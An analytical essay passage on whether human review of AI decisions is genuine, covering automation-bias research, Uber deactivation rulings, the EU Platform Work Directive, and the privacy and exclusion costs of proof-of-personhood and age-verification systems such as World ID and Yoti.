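Suppose a translator runs a 40-page manual through a translation program, compares every sentence with the original and corrects the mistakes. If the client wants an accurate manual and someone to answer for it, the translator has done the human part of the work. The translator can honestly describe the result as "AI draft, checked in full by a person." A translator who skims the draft and signs the same statement has not done the human part, although the two manuals might be nearly identical.

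The same method would fail for a client who buys human translations to train a translation program. A publisher who hires a poet to translate poems is probably also paying for the poet's own choice of words, which a machine draft would influence even if the poet changed most of the lines. Readers might be even stricter. If they react as Mandel and Imas's bidders did, a poet who discloses that AI suggested a single rhyme could lose much of the premium. Workers who honestly describe mixed work may therefore earn less than McGurk and Khachaturov's standard would justify, which gives them a reason to hide small uses of AI.

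In the second case, a rater compares two chatbot answers, prefers A, and asks a model for a second opinion. The model picks B, and the rater switches. If the buyer wanted to know whether a piece of code works, the model may have helped by pointing out a bug that the rater then confirmed. But if the rating was meant to show which answer people like, it no longer has human origin, even though a person considered both answers and clicked the button.

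Second opinions also inflate the measured agreement between raters and the model. If they would independently agree on 70% of comparisons, and raters switch to the model's choice in half of the rest, measured agreement will be 85%. The buyer could conclude that the model is a good substitute for human raters and stop hiring them, based on ratings that partly came from the model. A platform that allows second opinions could have raters lock in their own choice first and record any change separately. The buyer could then use the first choice as the human preference and the second as a checked answer, though a rater could still consult the model before locking in the first.

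## Whether a verified person exercises judgment

The retailer from the kettle example could require a manager to approve every order its purchasing agent proposes, and to prove each time that a person is approving. Each order would then have a verified human approval, but the manager could approve orders without reading them, just as a rater can click whichever option a model selects.

### What a decision needs from a person

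Judgment requires information, time and the power to decide otherwise. How well a person decides also depends on their competence in the subject and whether they have a reason to care about the result.

Even if the manager has all the reports, enough time and the power to cancel an order, they might know nothing about kettles, or they might earn a bonus for speed and never hear about the bad orders that go through.

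A personhood credential doesn't show that any of these five conditions is met. The issuer never sees the order, and an anonymous credential can't reveal the manager's experience or rank. A professional license is some evidence of competence, and a delegation token can show that the manager has power over the budget. Whether the manager has the information, the time and a reason to care varies from one decision to the next, so no credential issued in advance can prove it.

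Judgment also differs from accuracy. A manager can study the evidence carefully and still choose a worse kettle than unsupervised software would. Some people want a human decision because they expect fewer mistakes. Others, such as the manufacturer whose kettle the agent dropped, want somebody who will listen to an objection and can act on it. Most research on human oversight measures accuracy, so it is more relevant to the first reason than the second.

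### People checking machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence or thinking the problem through. Linda Skitka and colleagues described two forms of it in a 1999 experiment, in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the other instruments were reliable and contradicted it.

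Experienced professionals make the same kind of mistake as the students in the simulator. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

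People can defer to AI in hiring too. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen résumés with a simulated AI that favored applicants of one race. When the bias was severe, participants chose the applicants it favored up to 90% of the time. In an earlier study, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one, apparently because they made less effort. An employer who buys a better system may therefore get less judgment from the person supervising it.

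Holding people accountable can reduce the problem. In a 2000 follow-up study, Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those students made fewer automation errors. A manager who expects questions about bad orders probably reads more orders.

### When people improve the result

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. In tasks that required people to create something, such as a text, there was an average gain, but it was too uncertain to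 distinguish from zero.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one study, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%.

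A little algebra helps explain the difference. Suppose an AI makes a yes-or-no decision correctly with probability a. A reviewer reverses a share c of its wrong decisions and a share s of its right ones. The final accuracy is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c,

so the reviewer helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than a × s. Take a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the correct decisions. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to 92.4%. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer lowers it to 97.4%. As AI improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil.

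The experiments ended in 2023, and AI systems have become much better since then, so AI probably outperforms people in more decisions now. But the experiments leave out information that only a person on the spot has. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had produced wrong risk scores for some cases. The screeners did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, and the authority to disagree.

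### How often users approve an agent's actions

The best figures on how often people approve AI agents' actions come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally requests its user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. This rate doesn't measure how many requests users read, because careful users would also approve 93% if that share of the proposed actions were good.

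Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), comes closer to measuring approval without review. New users let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. In those sessions, the agent did not have to wait for the user to review an action before taking it.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had evidently stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent, stepping in when something looked wrong. This can be sensible in programming, where tests catch many mistakes and a programmer can usually undo a change. Hiring someone or sending a payment is harder to reverse. The programming figures therefore can't be applied directly to purchasing, but they show how readily people stop approving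 each action.

### Forty-eight seconds per decision

A person who has to approve 600 decisions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each if they take no breaks. With 6,000 decisions, the time falls to 4.8 seconds.

Suppose each decision is whether to accept an 80-word review of a kettle. At 240 words a minute, reading it takes 20 seconds. A person with 48 seconds can finish the review and think about it for 28 seconds. With 4.8 seconds, the same person can read only about 19 words.

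A company can pay more people to do the work. If a fair decision takes five minutes, one person can make 96 a day, so 6,000 decisions a day require 63 people. With only one reviewer, the company could have that person properly review a random sample of 96 cases and let the software decide the rest. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, it makes 120 mistakes a day, and the sample will contain about two of them. Over several weeks, the sample helps estimate how often the software is wrong, but reviewing it helps hardly any of the people affected by the mistakes.

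The company could instead send the reviewer the 96 cases the software is least certain about. This works well if the mistakes are among them. It fails when the software is confident and wrong, which is also when a reviewer is likely to trust the software's answer.

People can also exercise judgment by setting the rule instead of deciding each case. A manager who spends an afternoon choosing which kinds of review to reject influences all 6,000 decisions. But if an honest review happens to fit the rule, no one considers that review individually, so a company that works this way needs people free to handle appeals.

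### Laws that ask for a human decision

Many governments require human oversight of automated decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system on the grounds that an official approves its output. He proposes that agencies instead justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

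Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

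The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies can avoid it by having a person take a real part in the decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) describes EU guidelines under which a symbolic part is not enough, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The rule can also apply before a person is involved. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) discusses a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a score counts as a decision if the recipient relies heavily on the score. A labor platform that buys fraud scores from another company and follows them almost automatically may therefore still fall under the rule, even if an employee presses the final button.

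### How a court looked for judgment at Uber

Four Uber drivers lost their accounts because the company suspected fraud, and they argued that software had dismissed them. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber responded that the software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the decision. Uber also said its internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

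The Amsterdam District Court accepted that a specialized team had investigated, as summarized in De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling for three of the four drivers.

The appeal court wanted to know who the members of Uber's risk team were and what they had contributed, though nobody disputed that they were people. They worked at an office in Krakow, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, according to *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement from Worker Info Exchange, which brought the case. The court found no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them answer the accusation.

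The court also looked for signs that the reviewers could affect the result, but Uber did not explain how they had influenced these decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

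The court found real human intervention plausible in the fourth driver's case because Uber had interviewed the driver before the dismissal. An interview gives a reviewer new information and the driver a chance to object. But the interviewer could have lacked the power to stop the dismissal, or could have decided beforehand, so the interview was weaker evidence of judgment than a record of changed decisions would have been.

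Uber lost on this point because it could not show what its reviewers had done, which gives other companies a reason to keep records. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain two of the dismissals. The drivers' union ADCU reported that the company owed €584,000 in penalties (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

Metikoš objects to another part of the appeal ruling, in which the court applied this right to an explanation only to solely automated decisions. A driver dismissed by a person who relied heavily on an algorithm could therefore have a weaker right to know how it worked. The objection is serious because a company that adds a real but superficial human step might then have to explain less. Austria's data protection authority had read the same right more broadly in 2020.

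### An €825 million fine

In a separate case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 drivers in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the case covered temporary deactivation for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivation for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

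Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human review and ways for drivers to dispute decisions (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, reported in October that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and that there was no final court decision yet (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

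Article 22 is harder to apply when decisions are small and frequent. In 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's automated pricing, taken as a whole, affects drivers considerably because it applies to every trip. A new class action, described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, alleges that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation violate Article 22. If the claim succeeds, Uber might have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it sets pay, because no reviewer could consider every fare separately.

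### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), has more detailed rules for apps and websites that organize paid work. About 43 million people in the EU do such work, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). If a platform controls the work, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on automated management also protect genuinely self-employed people and cover online work as well as deliveries and rides.

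Article 10, on human oversight, requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Platforms must have enough staff to do this, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal or other punishment for using that authority, which matters because employees who fear being fired have little real power to disagree.

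Under the strictest rule, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. But a platform that detects a stranger using a rented delivery account may have to leave it open until someone has reviewed the case, so it needs reviewers on duty at night too.

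Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system made or supported, and talk to a contact person with the authority to discuss it. For suspensions, closed accounts and refused payments, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

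These provisions address power, competence and part of the information problem, but they don't set a minimum time per case. A platform could still give one trained and authorized employee 6,000 suspensions a day to review, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough staff.

Article 7, which bears on uniqueness checks, bars platforms from using automated systems to establish a worker's identity by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's. A platform may still compare a driver's selfie with a picture the driver supplied earlier, if the GDPR allows it. That comparison can reveal that someone else is using the account, but not that the driver has a second account under another name.

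To catch the second account, a platform would usually compare each new face with every face already enrolled. Article 7 appears to forbid this. A platform might reply that it is only checking whether the person is new, not who they are, and that argument is more plausible if the search returns only "match" or "no match". The outcome may depend on national laws and the courts. Meanwhile, the ban gives platforms a reason to accept credentials from outside issuers instead of searching faces themselves.

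EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to turn the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. On December 1, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half the others were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) put the final number at four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

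The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If an algorithm closes a worker's account today, in most of the EU that worker still has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. The European Commission can sue countries that miss the deadline, and the court can fine them.

The directive is also aimed at platforms rather than their clients. If the retailer's agent stops choosing a certain freelancer, nobody has closed an account, and the rule on human decisions probably doesn't apply.

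### What evidence of judgment would look like

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires that AI systems used in high-risk areas, which include hiring and the management of workers, be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people biometrically, it also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately. A second person helps only if they don't simply trust the first. If each misses 30% of errors independently, both will miss the same error 9% of the time, but if they make the same mistakes, both will miss it 30% of the time.

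Rules like these make it possible for a verified person to exercise judgment. A buyer, regulator or court needs evidence from that person's decisions to find out whether they did.

A reviewer's written reasons are useful evidence of judgment if they contain something the software did not supply. "The driver sent a repair bill that explains the detour" shows that somebody looked at new evidence, while "Fraud confirmed" only repeats a label. But a reviewer can ask a chatbot to write convincing reasons, so the reasons may again not come from a human. A reviewer who doesn't know the case would find it harder to answer a follow-up question from the affected worker than to produce written reasons.

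Overrides show that an employee can disagree with the software. If an employee has approved 10,000 dismissals and reversed none, either the software is extraordinarily good or the employee isn't deciding anything. An auditor can't tell which from the count alone, and a company could also reward staff for reversing a fixed share of cases at random. The auditor should therefore check whether employees reversed the right cases and whether the reversals took effect.

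**Seeded errors** test this more directly. The company slips decisions it knows to be wrong into the reviewer's queue, counts how many the reviewer catches, and removes the rest before they affect anyone. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. Suppose a reviewer catches 35 of 50 seeded errors, or 70%, and also corrects 84 real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, there were about 120 of them, and about 36 got through. With only 50 seeded errors, the true catch rate could easily be 13 points higher or lower.

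The company has to count wrongful reversals too, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every seed. Seeds that look artificial are easier to spot and will make a reviewer seem better than they are. The method may also improve reviewers' work, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

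**A first decision without the machine** shows whether the reviewer has a view of their own. The reviewer records a choice before seeing the recommendation, as in the earlier rater example. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs, which make people think before accepting an AI's advice, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Such designs also take longer to use, so a company that adopts them needs more reviewers.

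The same records can be matched to the conditions of judgment:

| Condition | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The files the reviewer opened; contact with the affected person | A file can be open and unread |
| Time | Time spent on each case, compared with its length | The reviewer may have been doing something else |
| Competence | Training; share of seeded errors caught | Seeded errors may be easier than real ones |
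| Power | Reversals that took effect | A company may set a quota |
| A reason to care | Consequences for careless approval and none for honest disagreement | Blame can make reviewers reject too much |

Most of this evidence concerns a reviewer's habits over hundreds of cases. A manager who catches 95% of seeded errors may still have been distracted when the agent stopped stocking a particular kettle. The manufacturer can learn more about that decision by sending the manager a new test report and asking whether it changes anything. If the manager can explain why it does or doesn't, and could still restock the kettle, the manufacturer has at least reached someone who can decide.

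## Privacy, exclusion and control over access to work

Workers who review kettles may have to let a company scan their eyes or photograph their passports to prove that they are human. Some will lose work because the software wrongly rejects them or because they have no passport or suitable phone. Most of these burdens fall on honest workers, because an operator who rents forty accounts leaves the scanning to the accounts' owners.

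### Orders against World

In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, banned World from collecting data for up to three months. People had complained that World gave them too little information, scanned minors and did not let users withdraw their consent, according to the AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024). Spain's National Court upheld the ban, according to the law firm Letslaw. In June 2024, Tools for Humanity made a binding commitment to suspend its activity.

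Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA, examined World's iris codes under the GDPR and coordinated its decision with the other European authorities concerned. The decision (BayLDA, 2025) reprimands the Worldcoin Foundation for storing the codes as plain text for almost ten months. It also orders the foundation to delete the codes it had collected, get explicit consent before comparing codes, and erase users' data on request. The foundation would owe €50,000 for each of these orders it failed to follow.

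The foundation argued that an iris code is not personal data, because no name is attached to it and the system checks only whether someone is a new person, not which person. It also objected that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID. Erasure does conflict with uniqueness, because a banned worker who had their iris code deleted could enroll again and return under a new nullifier. But if they can't have it deleted, an organization keeps their biometric data against their will, perhaps for life. A waiting period between deletion and re-enrollment would slow this abuse but not end it.

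World appealed, and DL News reported that a Bavarian court would review the decision. Damien Kieran, chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, said in Biometric Update that the decision concerned practices the company had given up. He is right about the plain-text storage, but the orders also cover the split codes that replaced it.

World says its current system makes the data anonymous as soon as it leaves the Orb. The company planned to return to Spain on that basis in February 2026, starting in Barcelona. AEPD (2026) responded with a formal warning that the planned scans might break the law. The agency thought a code that shows whether someone has enrolled before could well be biometric data, even without a name attached. It also doubted that users fully control data held in an app that Tools for Humanity supplies. World postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity'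 Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

Lucía Camacho of the Latin American group Derechos Digitales argues in the group's *The iris business in Latin America* (2026) that technology companies convert personal data into other kinds of information and then tell regulators that no personal data is left to protect. Splitting the iris codes protects people against theft, but it does less for someone who objects to the comparison itself, because the system can still recognize their eyes.

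Authorities outside the EU have objected on several grounds:

| Place and date | Main objections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, May 2024 | Face and iris images were excessive for the purpose | Order to stop collecting them |
| South Korea, September 2024 | Poor information for users; transfers of data abroad | Fines of about 1.1 billion won, but no ban |
| Brazil, January 2025 | Payment could distort consent | Ban on paying for scans |
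| Kenya, May 2025 | No proper impact assessment; consent obtained with tokens | High Court order to delete the data |
| Colombia, October 2025 | Invalid consent and poor information | Order to close the operation and delete the data |

### Consent in exchange for tokens

The Brazilian and Kenyan decisions both depended partly on whether people can consent freely when they are paid. In Kenya in 2023, people who enrolled received tokens worth about $50. At Indonesia's median income of $0.72 an hour, that would be about 69 hours' pay.

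World replies that enrollment is voluntary. People also accept money to take part in medical trials that they wouldn't join for free, and banning payment takes an option away from poor people. But ethics committees review what trials pay, and participants can usually drop out, while someone who regrets an iris scan can't replace the iris. Paid consent can still be valid, but payment makes clear information and a working way to withdraw more important, and the Spanish complaints were about both.

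For its return to Spain, World planned to replace the tokens with benefits such as digital subscriptions. In a labor market, the reward for enrolling could be much larger than tokens or subscriptions. If a platform admits only workers with a World ID, people who want to work there accept the scan in exchange for access to an income, even if World pays them nothing.

The AEPD addressed a similar problem on December 3, 2026, in a guide to biometric systems that control entry to buildings. As summarized in El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), explicit consent can be valid if it is truly free, and offering a real alternative, even if not an identical one, is especially important to that freedom. In some sectors, however, the agency considers consent insufficient and wants specific legislation. A labor platform that followed the same reasoning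 would offer workers another way to prove they are human and would not give worse jobs to those who chose it.

### What deployed checks collect

Cryptography can hide a worker's identity only if platforms use it. When a law requires American websites to check users' ages but lets them choose the method, companies use selfies and photos of documents. A labor platform might request the same images to check that a worker is a person.

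Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026), in *Papers, Please*, looked for age-check services on the home pages of a million popular websites, as seen from Texas, Georgia and New York. In Texas and Georgia, which require the checks for some content, one company, Yoti, served more than 60% of the sites where they found a service. They then analyzed Yoti's system to see what data it sends and to whom.

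When a visitor starts a check, Yoti's page contacts outside services to look up the visitor's network address and location, so those services can tell that someone at that address is using Yoti. If the visitor chooses a selfie, Yoti receives the photo along with details such as the device's memory, processor type and operating system version. Minocha and colleagues saw little need for these details in estimating age, and think that, combined with the network address, they could probably identify the device.

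A visitor who shows a driver's license sends Yoti a photograph of it, and Yoti checks the information against motor vehicle records or, in some cases, with a data broker. A credit card check involves the visitor's bank and the payment company Stripe. Stripe also received the address of the website the visitor was trying to reach. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* reports that Yoti says it has fixed this leak, but the researchers have not confirmed the fix.

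Yoti's policy is to delete the data from most kinds of check as soon as the check is complete. It keeps the results for up to six months, and a manual review of a document can take up to 28 days and may involve staff in India. Deletion limits the damage from a later theft, but users can't verify that it has happened. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that had handled appeals over age checks.

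Collecting all this data did not make the check secure. Minocha and colleagues wrote a browser extension that replaced the camera image with a selfie of their choice, and Yoti's server accepted it. A freelancer could therefore give a photo of their face and a driver's license to a platform that still admits impostors.

These results describe one company's system at one time, and other companies may collect less. But Yoti is the market leader and told the US Supreme Court that age checks don't unreasonably intrude on adults' privacy. Spain has since fined Yoti €950,000 over biometric data. Yoti is appealing and withdrew its identity app from Spain in September (Burt, 2026, *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security*).

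### A courier the software didn't recognize

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, started delivering for Uber Eats in 2019. He regularly had to submit a selfie through the app to show that he was the account's owner. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him after a failed check, citing continued mismatches between his photos. He took the company to an employment tribunal with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and the ADCU union, arguing that the face check discriminated against him because of his race.

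Uber denied that automated face verification was the reason Manjang temporarily lost access, and said its checks include "robust human review". It settled in March 2024 with a payment to Manjang, who had returned to work on the platform, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the software was biased. The Commission was also troubled that Manjang had no effective way to challenge the decision.

NIST tested 189 face recognition programs in 2019 and found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The rate of failing to recognize the same person in two pictures, the mistake that can lock out a courier, usually differed by less than a factor of three. The differences in false match rates matter more when a platform searches for duplicate accounts.

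Even a low error rate affects many people. If a platform makes 1 million checks a day and wrongly rejects 0.1% of honest workers, it locks out about 1,000 people a day. If each waits two weeks for a reply, the longest the Platform Work Directive allows, about 14,000 people are locked out at any time. A worker who earns $40 a day and would have worked ten days in those two weeks loses $400.

If each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting a worker, someone who takes one check on each of 250 working days has a 22% chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a year (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰). If the error rate is three times as high for that worker's group, the chance rises to 53%.

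If these errors were random, a second attempt would fix nearly all of them, leaving about one person a day who fails twice. But a worker with an old profile picture or a poor camera will probably fail again for the same reason, so a platform can't settle such a case by repeating the test.

Platforms say they need face checks because people rent out accounts, and that most of those who fail are not the owners. Whether the second claim is true depends on how common renting is. Suppose the software catches 95% of impostors and wrongly rejects 0.1% of honest users. If 5% of checks involve an impostor, about 98% of rejected users are impostors. If only 0.1% do, more than half of rejected users are honest. A platform that doesn't know how common impostors are can't tell whether a failed check is strong evidence, so it should let people keep working while it investigates, at least when the job doesn't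 put customers at risk.

### People without the right papers or phone

As *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) explains, document checks are reliable because official documents are, but they exclude anyone who has neither suitable documents nor an existing relationship with an identity provider. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have a document that a particular platform won't accept.

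The EU's wallet is free for residents, but it runs on a phone they have to pay for. Porcelli acknowledges that the Clear Human Web would exclude people without a suitable device and people who live outside the EU. The residency limit might be acceptable for a site with European readers, but on a freelance marketplace it would shut out workers in Kenya or the Philippines who compete for the same jobs.

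An issuer can also withdraw after someone has enrolled. When Yoti left Spain, existing users could keep the app but no longer received updates (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). A worker whose only credential came from a departing company might have to enroll again with another issuer, through no fault of their own or the platform's.

Some people who have the documents refuse to show them. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, studied 1,635 adults who had to pass an age check to reach R-rated content. When the check only asked them to tick a box, 99% completed it, but just 23% to 27% completed one that required a government ID. Workers who need money would surely refuse less often because they would lose more by refusing, so their compliance wouldn't show that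 they minded less.

Developers propose having several credential issuers, so that a person without a passport could use an iris scan or a vouching network. This works only if platforms accept every issuer, and each additional issuer can let a dishonest person open another account. A platform could instead allow each worker one exception and check it by hand, but people who apply that way may wait longer to start earning.

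### Who can end access to paid work

Revoking a worker's proof-of-personhood credential can shut them out of every platform that relies on it, while a ban by one platform affects only jobs there. If three marketplaces each accept only World ID, a worker who loses it can't work on any of them, however good the worker's ratings are.

Governments have the same power over credentials based on state documents. Minocha and colleagues warn that the current standard for digital driver's licenses doesn't describe how to handle revocation, so a badly designed system could let officials cut off a citizen's internet access by invalidating an ID. In Porcelli's design, tokens a person already holds remain valid until the period ends, so with monthly periods, a journalist whose credential the state revokes could keep working for up to a month. Longer periods would give the journalist more time to appeal,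 but would also let a thief use stolen tokens for longer.

Better cryptography doesn't remove an issuer's power to exclude workers by revoking their credentials. A zero-knowledge proof can hide which credential a worker has, but a system that recognizes revocation must still reject a revoked one. The remedies are legal and organizational: written reasons for the revocation, a chance to appeal before it takes effect, and more than one issuer that platforms accept.

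A check can also become compulsory in practice without any law. Suppose a marketplace has 90 honest accounts and 10 fake ones, and offers a voluntary "verified human" badge that fakes can't get. If 80 of the honest workers take it, half the accounts without a badge are fake. Clients will reasonably avoid those accounts, and the ten honest workers who declined the badge to protect their privacy will lose business even though it is still officially optional. Workers who refuse the check lose more business as more of the others accept it.

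Age checks have also spread to places where no law requires them. Minocha and colleagues found age-check services on 619 websites accessed from New York, which had no such law at the time. According to Georgia Tech, most of those sites appear to be covered by laws in other states, so the companies may have found it easier to run one system for everyone. A global labor platform might likewise apply the strictest identity rule it faces to all its users.

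### Watching workers to show they are human

Platforms that don't trust a one-time check that a worker is human may want to monitor workers continuously. On hourly jobs, Upwork's time tracker documents the hours a client pays for by counting keystrokes and mouse clicks and taking about six screenshots an hour of whatever is on the screen. A platform could use the same records as evidence that a person, not an agent, did the work.

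A record of hours can protect workers from a client who refuses to pay. But such records are poor evidence that a worker is human, because software such as Westwood's survey program can imitate them. Collecting more of them mainly reveals more about honest workers, including how long they pause and what else they have open.

European regulators have objected to less ambitious monitoring. In February 2024 the UK's Information Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, who had no clear way to opt out. In December 2024 France's CNIL fined a real estate company €40,000, partly for software that took screenshots and counted pauses in typing as inactivity. A platform would struggle to argue that it needs such methods to prove workers are human, because spot checks or a supervised sample could give better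 evidence with much less data.

### How people see personhood credentials

Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people online for *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation*, after studying existing systems and app store reviews of some of them. Participants were skeptical, partly because a new technology might carry unknown risks. They also saw benefits, such as fairer access for legitimate users of games and survey platforms.

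What participants would accept depended on the kind of data, who issued the credential, whether they had to enroll in person, and the type of service, such as financial or health. In the design exercises, participants suggested credentials that expire, government supervision of issuers, and periodic biometric checks to ensure that only the owner uses a credential.

The last suggestion would make renting harder, but it would also bring back the repeated face checks that locked Manjang out. People may like such a check more when they imagine it stopping an impostor than failing to recognize them. The study can identify people's worries, but its 23 participants are too few to estimate how common each worry is. It also didn't test what participants would do if their income depended on enrolling.

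### One identity per person

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has an objection that applies even if the cryptography works perfectly. He argued in a June 2025 blog post, described in Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks*, that the danger comes "specifically from attempting to uphold a one-identity-per-person property".

Pseudonyms usually protect people because one person can have several. A freelancer might translate contracts under one name and erotic novels under another on the same marketplace. A nullifier prevents the freelancer's accounts on different platforms from being linked, but a limit of one account per platform forces both kinds of work into a single profile.

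The limit also helps anyone who can pressure people into revealing their accounts. An employer who asks to see an applicant's account can't normally know whether there is a second one. If the system guarantees that there isn't, the applicant can't keep anything private on another account. Buterin, whose essay ChainCatcher carries in translation, also worries that a government could force people to reveal the secret behind their credential. Anyone who has the secret can enter it into the nullifier formula with each site's name to find the person's account there.

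He would prefer a system in which a few identities are cheap and many are expensive, ideally with the total price of N identities proportional to N². If the first cost $1, two would cost $4 in total and forty would cost $1,600. The translator could manage that, but it would not be much of an obstacle in a labor market. An operator whose forty accounts each earn $36 a day would recover the $1,600 in just over a day, and could avoid the rising price by renting one account from each of forty people.

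In practice, Vitalik Buterin recommends "pluralistic" identity, in which people can rely on many issuers and none dominates, as CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says pluralistic ZK digital IDs are the ‘best realistic solution’* reports. This would also help people whom one issuer rejects, but it would weaken the guarantee that each person has only one identity. A marketplace could partly protect privacy by giving each verified person two or three public profiles and linking them only when it enforces a ban, though it would still know which profiles belong to the same person.

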